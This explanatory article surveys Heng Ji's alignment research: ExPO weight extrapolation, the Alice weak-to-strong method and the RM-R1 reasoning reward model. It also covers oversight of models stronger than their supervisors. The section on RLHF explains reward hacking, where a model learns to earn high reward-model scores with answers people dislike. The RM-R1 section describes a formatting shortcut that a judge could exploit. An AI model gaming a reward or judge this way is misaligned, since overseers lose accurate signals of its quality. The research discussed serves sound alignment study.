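# Heng Ji's research on weak-to-strong alignment, reasoning reward models and trustworthy language models

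## Who is Heng Ji, and how does her work bear on AI alignment?

Heng Ji is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). She works on natural language processing (NLP), the computing field that deals with human language, and is best known for her research on information extraction, the automatic recovery of facts from text. Since 2024 she has also co-authored papers on the alignment of language models. In these papers, alignment means only making a model's answers fit human preferences, as measured by benchmarks and preference judgments. The main papers are ExPO (2024), which strengthens a model by doing arithmetic on its weights (the numbers set during training); Alice (2025), in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one; and RM-R1 (2025), which presents a model that reasons before it judges other models' answers. Her group also studies why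 language models state falsehoods and how to steer what they write.

### From information extraction to trustworthy text

Ji earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in computational linguistics at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She completed a doctorate in computer science at New York University in 2008 under Ralph Grishman. Grishman had co-led the Message Understanding Conferences, which the US defense research agency DARPA started in the late 1980s and which gave rise to the field of information extraction. Ji's dissertation was about training the parts of an extraction system jointly, so that each could use information from the others. She taught first at Queens College of the City University of New York, where she founded the Blender Lab, then moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2013 and to UIUC in 2019. Her official biography, the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's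 *Heng Ji*, also lists her as an Amazon Scholar and as founding director of AICE, a center for conversational AI research run jointly by Amazon and the university. AICE was still awarding grants in October 2026, according to the School of Information Sciences' *Jiaqi Ma receives AICE grant* (2026).

A sentence from her own career will do to explain information extraction: "In 2013 Heng Ji joined Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as an associate professor." An extraction system labels "Heng Ji" as a person and the institute as an organization, recognizes "joined" as the sign of a new job, and fills in a record:

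- Event: start of employment
- Person: Heng Ji
- Employer: Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute
- Position: associate professor
- Date: 2013

A computer can search such records, add them up, and compare them across documents. Comparing them is harder, because if another article gives the year as 2014, the system has to work out whether both articles describe the same event and which one to believe.

An extracted record is correct only if the text supports it, and it can include a reference to the sentence it came from. A language model on its own offers no such check, because it produces a likely continuation of the text so far, which can be false. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. The problem was familiar to Ji, who had worked for fifteen years on whether machines got their facts right.

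SmartBook, a system that Ji's team and collaborators presented in 2023, uses both approaches. According to Amazon Science's *Helping people stay reliably informed, so they can make good choices*, it drafts situation reports on the war in Ukraine by extracting events, people, places and weapons from news articles and arranging them on a timeline. A language model writes the summaries from the extracted claims, and the reports link those claims to their sources. An expert analyst who edited the drafts added detail and removed only about 2% of the content. That is encouraging for a first draft, but one analyst's deletions are a rough measure of accuracy, since an editor can leave in an error she has no reason to suspect.

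### The 2023 research agenda

After ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 disrupted academic NLP, Ji was the last of eleven authors on *Defining a New NLP Playground* (Li, Han et al., 2023), a position paper about what the field should do next. Li, Han and colleagues traced the problem to a way of working that the field had adopted in the early 1990s. Researchers picked a task, built a dataset of inputs and desired outputs, chose a metric, and then improved the score. Work that did not fit this pattern got little attention. Once one large model could go from raw text to finished answer, many of the intermediate steps that researchers had been refining were no longer needed, and "dozens of Ph.D. theses lost their point". They put the cost of running such a model at six figures a month, more than nearly any university could afford. Academics therefore had to look for things that large models could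 not do in principle, or for useful applications that needed no retraining.

The paper proposed more than twenty research directions, each meant to be large enough for a dissertation. Some were theoretical, such as whether a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer) is a valid argument or is made up to fit the conclusion. Others concerned where a model stores knowledge, how to update it without damaging the rest, and how to keep generated text faithful to the facts. The paper also called for better evaluation and for models that learn from images, simulated environments and conversation with people. It warned that language models used as judges favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. The last group of directions connected NLP with other concerns, including social bias, science and education.

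Much of this did become the group's work. Factuality grew into its research on hallucination, and its work on steering corresponds to the proposal to let users control the sentiment, political stance and moral values of generated text. The Blender Lab's member list includes researchers on the science of large language models, on knowledge updating and misinformation, on debiasing and on agents (models that act through tools), but nobody on it gives education as a topic. Chemistry has become a large theme. The abstract of Ji's August 2025 talk in *Invited talks*, from the major AI conference IJCAI, presents a model that proposes modified drug molecules and reports improvement on five of six chemical functions across 430 approved drugs. The interest in creativity continues in her project on agents that "think with imagination", which Capital One is funding for 2026–27.

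The 2023 paper had no separate entry for alignment. Li and colleagues treated learning from general human preferences as existing practice, to be extended with spoken or written feedback and demonstrations. They also suspected that training models to avoid toxic output had made the models handle morally difficult fiction badly. The later alignment papers were therefore hardly carrying out a plan from the 2023 paper, but they do fit its constraints. ExPO needs no additional training, and *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), the ExPO paper's current title, reports that the method can be tuned on a model with seven billion weights using a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor, which a university can afford.

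### What Ji has said about trust and risk

In the Amazon interview, posted on 2 August 2023 (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2023), Ji spoke mostly about reliable information. She warned that the difficulty of telling good information from bad would become "a serious societal problem" if neglected. She saw "a trade-off between creativity and truthfulness" in conversational AI but thought new algorithms could achieve both. Her advice to students closely matched the position paper and included the same Chinese proverb, which says that trees die when moved but people prosper. Her biography says she was invited to testify as an AI expert before a US House committee in 2023 and to speak at a federal briefing on information integrity that year.

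Ji's formal role in AI safety dates from June 2025, when the bank Capital One pledged $3 million over five years for a UIUC center on generative AI safety, knowledge systems and cybersecurity, with Ji as director. In *Capital One and University of Illinois Launch ASKS Center*, Adams (2025) quoted her as saying that the models have remarkable abilities but that there is a "long way to go before we can rely on them" for complex decisions. An ASKS document attributes models' false statements to disorganized internal knowledge, a bias towards common entities and knowledge that quickly goes out of date, an explanation one would expect from an information extraction researcher.

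Two months later Ji sat on a panel with Yoshua Bengio and others about how far away artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists safety and governance among the topics for debate but gives no panelist's position. In her keynote at the NLP conference EMNLP that November, Ji told the field that it was too absorbed in processing data and was discovering nothing new, according to an attendee's account reprinted in Adams (2025), *CS professor Heng Ji makes "a powerful, necessary call"*. The interview, the talk abstracts and these announcements contain no view of hers on catastrophic risk from AI or on how to govern AI.

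### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

All of Ji's alignment papers are about changing some part of the process that turns raw text into an assistant. That process begins with pretraining, in which a model goes through an enormous body of text and its weights are adjusted at each point to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model knows a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with three more, because the web contains lists of questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe that even GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions after pretraining alone.

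Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-word training on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. The resulting saved model is called the SFT checkpoint. Imitation is limited because each example shows one good answer but not how much worse another would have been.

Preference data supplies that. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

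P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. After that, the annotators are no longer needed. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT checkpoint.

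The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Where its scores differ from that judgment, a language model trained on them can learn to earn high scores with answers that people would dislike. This is called reward hacking, and it is why the quality of the reward model matters so much. Some reward models produce more than a score. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes RM-R1 as first deriving a rubric, or list of grading criteria, and then evaluating the candidate answers against it.

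Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on human choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, it divides the probability the model now assigns by the probability the SFT checkpoint assigned. If the preferred answer has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. They differ by a factor of four, and training increases that factor. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it depends just as heavily on the people who made the choices.

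### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

People who compare a model's answers may become unable to tell which one is better. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could say with confidence whether the code is safe to run or does what the user intended. They could not experiment on a superhuman model, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

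The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model on correct labels and record its score. They let it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. These scores define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

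If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong student trained on its labels scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, then PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that matched its supervisor would get 0%. PGR is sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78 and a ceiling at 80, half a point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 25 percentage points.

A student trained on faulty labels might simply learn the faults, which would leave PGR at zero. The hope is that the strong model already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining and needs the labels only to identify which task is wanted. The results partly support this. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But no method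 worked in every setting, and the results were particularly poor for reward modeling, on which RLHF depends. The paper concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

The analogy may also make the problem look easier than it is. The strong models were pretrained on a great deal of text by competent humans, so their data already contained examples of human-level performance. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. A future model may also be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's, which would make those mistakes easier to copy. And the ceiling in the formula requires correct labels, which nobody would have for problems beyond human judgment. Despite these limits, researchers have kept working on the setup. In *Allspark* (2026), a weak teacher and a student take turns extending one chain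 of thought, and training rewards the teacher when the student's final answer is correct.

### Ji's part in the three papers

In computer science, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. ExPO came mainly from Tsinghua and the University of California, Los Angeles, and Ji was a middle author, so it would be wrong to call it her method. She is the last author of both Alice and *RM-R1* (2025).

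The papers differ in how closely they address the problem that Burns and colleagues posed. Alice addresses it directly, with a weak teacher and a stronger student. RM-R1 tries to build a better judge, which does not have to be weaker than the model it assesses. ExPO originally had "weak-to-strong" in its title but uses no weak supervisor. It takes a model's weights before and after alignment training and moves them further in the same direction.

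## Can weaker models help to produce stronger or better-aligned ones?

ExPO and Alice are both called "weak-to-strong" methods but have little else in common. The weak model in ExPO is the SFT checkpoint from which alignment training started, whereas in Alice it is a separate, smaller network. Good results for one method are therefore not evidence that the other works, and only Alice is relevant to whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves.

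### ExPO: further in the same direction

Take an SFT checkpoint with weights θ0 and the aligned model θ1 that grew out of it, and mix the two weight by weight:

θ = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ1

At γ = 0 this is the SFT checkpoint, at γ = 1 it is the aligned model, and at γ = 0.5 it is a network halfway between them. Such a mixture could easily have produced nonsense. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the ExPO team tried it on several open models and found that the mixtures wrote fluent answers. Two reward models scored those answers between the endpoints, and the scores rose with γ. ExPO carries on past 1. Writing γ as 1 + α and rearranging gives

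θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0)

If alignment training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. ExPO applies the same formula to every weight in the model.

Ji had already worked on interpolation, the part of the line between 0 and 1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Yong Lin, Ji and colleagues, mixed the weights from before and after RLHF to recover abilities that the training had damaged, a loss known as the alignment tax. Research on interpolation continues with *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examines mixtures of ordinary instruction-following models and models trained to reason at length.

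Why should going past the aligned model help? Let ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

ω(θ0 + γ(θ1 − θ0)) ≈ ω(θ0) + γ ∇ω(θ0) · (θ1 − θ0)

The product at the end is the slope along the line. Setting γ = 1 shows that this slope roughly equals ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive if alignment training improved the model. A larger γ should then give a better model, even when γ is greater than 1.

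This works only while the total change in the weights stays small. In one seven-billion-weight model, the team found that DPO had shifted the weights about 1/28 as far as SFT had, which is encouraging. But the argument doesn't show how far to move the weights. Under its straight-line approximation, increasing α would always improve the model, whereas the real models got sharply worse once α was too large, and produced gibberish or failed to stop generating text. The team therefore had to find α by trial, using an outside reward model to score answers to 1,000 prompts.

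Extrapolation does not work for some pairs of checkpoints. When the team used a pretrained model as θ0 and its SFT version as θ1, extrapolation usually brought no improvement and sometimes wrecked the model, probably because SFT moves the weights too far and adds new knowledge. Storm-7B, a model trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at α = 0.1. The method also requires one checkpoint to have been trained from the other, because two networks trained separately can store the same ability in different weights, and the difference between them then does not point towards a better model. For models whose weights have changed a lot, the team suggests using intermediate checkpoints and cites 2025 follow-up work by another group that combines extrapolation with merging.

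### What ExPO gains, and by whose judgment

The paper first appeared in April 2024, and the NLP conference ACL published it in July 2025 as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. Its broadest test covers twelve openly available models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, already aligned by DPO or RLHF. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 baseline. All twelve models improved their length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, by between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points, and half of them gained less than two. They also improved on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by at most 0.37 points. These gains are small, but the method takes almost no computation.

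In a second experiment, the team tested whether ExPO could replace part of the training. They stopped DPO after a fraction of its single pass through the preference data and then extrapolated.

| Share of DPO training | Best α | Length-controlled win rate before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

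With a fifth of the training, the extrapolated model beat the fully trained one by four points. It took about 3 hours of GPU time, including the search for α, instead of 12. A fairer comparison is with the last figure in the table, since the fully trained model can be extrapolated too. The gap then shrinks to about a point, which chance could easily produce with 805 instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence that extrapolation can cut computation by three quarters at roughly equal quality, but it does not establish that less training is better.

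The team thinks that longer training can spoil the direction. In its preference data, the preferred answers average 319 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers. To test this, the researchers sorted the data so that the pairs with the largest difference in length came first. After 20% of training, the length-biased model trained on the sorted data had a higher reward than the ordinary one, 5.05 against 4.37. ExPO then raised the biased model's reward only to 5.11, but raised the ordinary model's to 6.08. At 40% of training, no value of α they tried improved the biased model.

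ExPO amplifies whatever the training changed, good or bad. Even with unsorted data, the 20% model's average answer grew from 294 to 567 tokens. Among the twelve existing models, internlm2-20b gained 10.1 points in raw win rate but only 2.4 once the benchmark controlled for length, so most of its apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers. The alignment tax usually grows as well. The partially trained models had improved on a test of truthfulness and worsened at school mathematics, and extrapolation pushed both changes further, as earlier work by Lin and colleagues would suggest. That work reduced the tax by moving the opposite way along the line.

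Every judge in these experiments was a model. GPT-4 labelled the training preferences, a reward model's scores determined α, and versions of GPT-4 scored the benchmarks. ExPO uses little compute to improve models' scores from these judges, but it also reproduces the judges' mistakes.

### Alice: a small model helps to train a larger one

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Alice*, object that the student in Burns and colleagues' experiment imitates the teacher's answers, errors included, and has no chance to use its own knowledge. In their example, from the GSM8K collection of grade-school mathematics questions, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The small teacher takes half of 48 to be 20 and answers 68. Ordinary weak-to-strong training would train the student to answer 68. Under Alice, the student also receives a note that the teacher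 is uncertain about the division. The student works out 24 for May, answers 72, and then trains on its own corrected solution.

The teacher first learns the task from half of the training set, including the correct answers. For GSM8K, it imitates the human-written solutions that come with the dataset. For datasets that supply only answers, the teacher writes its own reasoning, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer. They then use the questions from the other half without the answers.

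For each of those questions, the teacher writes 100 solutions. The researchers group similar solutions using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. There might be one cluster of 70 solutions and another of 30. The researchers take a solution from the largest cluster as the teacher's answer. A much larger model, with about 70 billion weights, then reads one solution from each cluster and writes one or more first-person sentences about what the teacher seems unsure of.

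Meanwhile, the student answers the question on its own. It then sees its own answer, the teacher's answer and the uncertainty statement, and it may keep its answer, adopt the teacher's or write a new one. The prompt forbids answering "I don't know". The researchers then fine-tune the student on the answer it chooses.

When the weaker model is much smaller than the stronger one, cascade Alice trains in two steps. A model with 1.5 billion weights (1.5B) helps to train a 3B model, which then helps to train a 7B model.

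The reported gains are large. In the Qwen family, a 3B student scored 57.71% on GSM8K after imitating a 1.5B teacher's reasoning and answers, and 72.27% with Alice. Fine-tuning the same student model on correct solutions gave 61.26%. Across four teacher-student pairings from the Qwen and Llama families, Alice raised scores by an average of 4.0 percentage points on factual questions, 22.62 on mathematics and 12.11 on science questions that call for reasoning. Alice scored lower than ordinary weak-to-strong training on reasoning and answers in one of sixteen comparisons, where a Llama 3B student with a 1B teacher fell from 25.56% to 22.09% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

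Wu and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributed by removing it. The 7B Qwen student's GSM8K score dropped from 79.16% to 72.66% without the uncertainty statements, and to 76.78% without the middle-sized model. The cascade's benefit seems to depend on Alice, because ordinary weak-to-strong training did slightly worse through an intermediate model (67.53%) than with a 3B teacher directly (69.04%). The 67.53% is also a better baseline for cascade Alice than the 64.39% in the main comparison, and using it cuts the advantage from about 15 points to 12.

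### How much did the teacher contribute?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a small teacher can keep supervising much more capable students. Their experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that the students could already do the tasks and that Alice interfered with them less than the alternatives did.

To rule this out, one would want the student's score before any fine-tuning and the score of a student trained on its own unaided answers, but the paper reports neither. The closest substitute for the first is the developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which gives GSM8K results for the same instruction-tuned models as released.

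| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, tested by Qwen's developers | 73.2 | 86.7 | 91.6 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 48.18 | 61.26 | 70.99 |
| Fine-tuned on the weak teacher's solutions | – | 57.71 | 64.39 |
| Fine-tuned with Alice | – | 72.27 | 79.16 |

The first row was measured differently from the others. Qwen's developers used their own prompts and answer extraction, while the Alice experiments required an exact match with the reference answer. This may explain some of the difference, but formatting alone probably can't explain why the fine-tuned models score 12 to 29 points below the released ones. Most likely, fine-tuning on GSM8K's terse human solutions made these models worse by displacing fuller reasoning they had already learned. Alice would do less damage because it trains the student on text in the student's own style. In that case,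 Alice's advantage over a student trained on correct solutions would be a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

The measure from Burns and colleagues also shows that the ceiling is not an upper limit. On the 3B figures, Alice recovers (72.27 − 48.18) / (61.26 − 48.18), or 184%, of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

The comparison has another flaw on the other three datasets, where the students with true labels trained on bare answers but the Alice students trained on reasoning followed by an answer. Scoring on these datasets counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer, which favors longer responses. With the 3B Qwen student, even ordinary weak-to-strong training beat the supposed ceiling on both factual datasets once it included reasoning. Format alone can make a large difference. On GSM8K, for example, the same student scored 12.21% when it learned to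 give only the teacher's final number.

A 70-billion-parameter model, far more capable than the teacher or the student, writes the statements of the teacher's doubts. It is instructed to stay within what the teacher knows, and in the sample prompt it lists rival answers without choosing among them, but its choice of which disagreement to mention could point towards the error. The 6.5-point loss without the statements is the best evidence that the teacher's uncertainty helps, but it is therefore also evidence of help from a stronger model. The experiment is meant to imitate a situation where people are the weak supervisors and nobody stronger can describe their doubts for them, although people can describe their own doubts better than a 1.5B model can. Having the teacher write its own statements would show how much the larger model's help matters.

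In one of the paper's case studies, the teacher wrongly adds 135 and 265 to get 300, then shows uncertainty about how to apply a 600% increase. The uncertainty statement mentions only the percentage, but the student corrects both the percentage and the addition.

The weak teacher may still have been useful. Alice clearly beats imitation of the teacher, and a student that can reject bad labels is a sensible goal, but it remains unproved that the teacher supplied anything the student lacked.

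### Why imperfect labels can work

Burns and colleagues attribute weak-to-strong generalization to eliciting what the student already knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated whether knowledge that the small teacher has and the student lacks also contributes.

They needed a measure of how differently two models err. Raw agreement will not do, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each correct 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts chance:

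κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models in fact agreed on 91%, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Independent models have a κ of 0. The full version, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues tested twelve teacher-student pairs on fifteen language tasks and found that students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so that gap explains much of the original correlation. They acknowledge that a correlation cannot establish that the differences caused the improvement.

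Goel and colleagues also split the test questions by which models got them right. Where the teacher was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the weakly supervised student answered 71.9% correctly. The teacher cannot have supplied those answers, so this is elicitation. Where the teacher was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student answered 42.2% correctly. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it may be ordinary variation, since two training runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same questions.

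Unlike the Alice experiments, these included the untrained student. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the untrained student, 79.2% for the small teacher, 82.5% for the weakly supervised student and 86.3% for the student trained on true labels. So the "weak" teacher, a small model fine-tuned for the task, was more accurate than the larger student was before training. The published Qwen scores suggest the reverse on GSM8K, and a teacher that is less accurate than its untrained student can improve it much less.

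Complementary knowledge could also explain a mixed result in Alice. Wu and colleagues reported that replacing the Qwen 1.5B teacher of a 7B Qwen student with a Llama 1B model improved results on all four datasets, but their figures show improvement on only three. On GSM8K, the score fell from 76.78% to 70.66%. The Llama model was also much weaker at mathematics than the Qwen teacher, scoring 29.10% against 48.18% after training on correct solutions. A teacher from another model family makes different mistakes, but this helps the student only where the teacher is right often enough.

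Theoretical work on simplified networks specifies what the teacher and the student each contribute. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) assumes that a task needs a hard, general skill, which the student has from pretraining, and an easy, specialized one, which the teacher can show it. The teacher's labels are too poor for the student to learn the hard skill from them. A single training step on those labels can add the easy skill without removing the hard one, but too much training can make the student forget what it knew. Such forgetting is consistent with the drop in the Qwen scores, though the theorem concerns a far simpler model. The effect may also occur without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a student that starts from random weights and receives only the weak model's yes-or-no labels.

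If weak supervision works because models differ, the trend is unfavorable. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity also biased models used as judges. All nine judges in the study favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, when grading without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

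## Do reward models judge better when they reason first?

RLHF and ExPO's search for α both depend on a reward model's judgment. RM-R1 tries to improve that judgment by having the model reason before it chooses. Xiusi Chen, Gaotang Li and Ziqi Wang share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2026. Reasoning makes the reward model more accurate on benchmarks, mainly in mathematics and code. It is less clear whether the written reasons explain the model's choices, or whether training with it produces better language models.

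### From a score to a written judgment

Developers build a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number as the score for an answer. The model is fast, but a reader can't tell from the number what was wrong with the answer.

A generative reward model keeps the original layer and writes its judgment as text. Given a prompt and two answers, it might write that the second is better because it is more complete. *RM-R1* argues that such comments are often superficial, which would explain why generative models had usually performed worse than scalar ones. It uses the term "reasoning reward model" for a generative model that reasons through the comparison at length before choosing an answer.

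Following its instructions, RM-R1 first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, which covers open-ended conversation, style and safety questions, it writes a rubric suited to the question, weights each criterion, justifies the weights, and compares the answers while quoting or paraphrasing them. For reasoning, which covers mathematics, code and anything else that needs several steps of inference, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. The team calls the whole procedure "chain-of-rubrics". No program uses the weights to calculate a score, so the model can write "accuracy, 40%" and then ignore that weight when it judges the answers.

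### How RM-R1 learns to judge

The team started from Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions and trained them in two stages. In the first stage, called distillation, the models learned to imitate about 8,700 examples of good judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote the reasoning for these examples, but it reached the wrong verdict about a quarter of the time. In those cases, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new justification.

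A model trained by imitation can learn to write judgments that look good without learning to judge well, so the second stage used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons. The model wrote a judgment and received a reward of +1 if it picked the answer that the dataset marked as better and −1 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem:

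advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four judgments of one pair, and three are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training makes the words of the correct judgments more probable and those of the wrong one less probable. It also limits how far each update can go and penalizes drift from the starting model. RM-R1 sampled seven judgments per pair. When all seven agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair, so training concentrates on pairs where its judgments differ.

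A judge rewarded only for its verdict can learn shortcuts. In one part of the training data, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that no accepted answer had, so a judge could have earned full reward there just by looking for the marker. The team noticed this and removed that part, which was about 30% of their largest source.

They also trained versions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned long reasoning from 800,000 examples. These versions skipped the first stage. The prompt the paper prints for them calls for an evaluation and a verdict but does not mention rubrics.

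### Where the lead comes from

The team scored RM-R1 on three collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and avoids favoring an answer for its attractive style. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios and sometimes requires picking the best of several answers.

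| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5-Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o (generative) | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

The lead of "up to 4.9%" claimed in the abstract matches the relative gain over GPT-4o, which is 3.8 percentage points in absolute terms. In its slides for *RM-R1*, the team more modestly claims the best or nearly the best results among generative models.

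RM-R1's whole lead over INF-ORM comes from RM-Bench. INF-ORM scores higher on the other two benchmarks, and GPT-4o also beats RM-R1 on RMB. Within RM-Bench, the best RM-R1 model gets 91.8% of mathematics pairs right against INF-ORM's 65.6%, and 74.1% of code pairs against 56.8%, but the two are almost level on safety. Working out the answer also makes a judge less easily swayed by formatting. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, RM-R1 gets 76.7% right, while INF-ORM gets 44.8%, which is below chance. On the easy pairs, INF-ORM is slightly ahead, 91.8% to 89.5%.

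The result is weaker evidence for rubrics. The top model's printed prompt never asked for any, and the version that did write them averages almost the same. The team also added the ingredients one at a time to the 32B Qwen model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | RewardBench (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.8 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 3.7 |
| With rubrics as well | 90.1 | 0.6 |
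| With task classification as well | 90.8 | 0.7 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for two thirds of the improvement, although the paper says it is insufficient alone. Each later gain is about as large as the sampling error on a test of this size. Task classification helped most on reasoning questions, where scores rose from 94.2% to 96.3%, as one would expect if the benefit comes from solving the problem first. Distillation raised scores on ordinary chat from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered them by a point on reasoning.

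To test the effect of reasoning, the team fine-tuned the same model to output only the verdict. It averaged 77.4% across the three benchmarks, against 81.2% for RM-R1. The two models were also trained differently, since the answer-only model learned purely by imitation. When both models learned by imitation from the same 9,000 or so pairs, the reasoning model still scored higher, at 79.2% against 76.6%. However, the traces it learned from, written by Claude and o3, also gave it far more information than a bare verdict.

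*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because its 8B model can judge with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. Across three benchmarks, it averages 77.6% when it answers at once and 84.2% when it reasons first. Only the reasoning mode was trained with reinforcement learning, which may exaggerate the difference, but the result agrees with RM-R1's.

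The Qwen-based versions of RM-R1 average 73.9% at 7B, 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B, and the improvement over the untrained model also grows with size. The team describes this as a scaling law, but three model sizes are weak evidence for one. The 7B version scored well below Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model which scores responses without reasoning first and averaged 77.5%. The team also trained and tested a 14B model with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit.

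### RM-R1 against newer models and tests

RM-R1's lead over scalar models has not held up on newer tests. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven newer collections of comparisons. The 32B version averaged 70.4%, behind the scalar model INF-ORM at 71.8% and GPT-5 at 74.6%. On RewardBench 2, a successor to the original RewardBench, it scored 72.6% and INF-ORM scored 80.7%.

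Scalar models have also improved. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, over 300 times as many as RM-R1 used. The 8B model ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. In the *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* comparison, an 8B model from this series scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, within about a point of the best RM-R1 model, which is four times as large. So enough good data can make up for much of what reasoning added, though the newer base model probably helped too.

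Other reasoning reward models have also advanced. *Reward Reasoning Models*, a parallel project from 2025, used reinforcement learning without any example reasoning traces. The 8B model from Wu, Zhang and colleagues reaches 87.9% on RM-Bench by reasoning only when it is not confident enough to answer at once. *RM-OPD* (2026) averages 76.1% over 16 benchmark subsets, against 68.3% for the version of RM-R1 built on the same 7B DeepSeek model, so the gap comes from the training. By late 2026, RM-R1 was a standard baseline for new methods.

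### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

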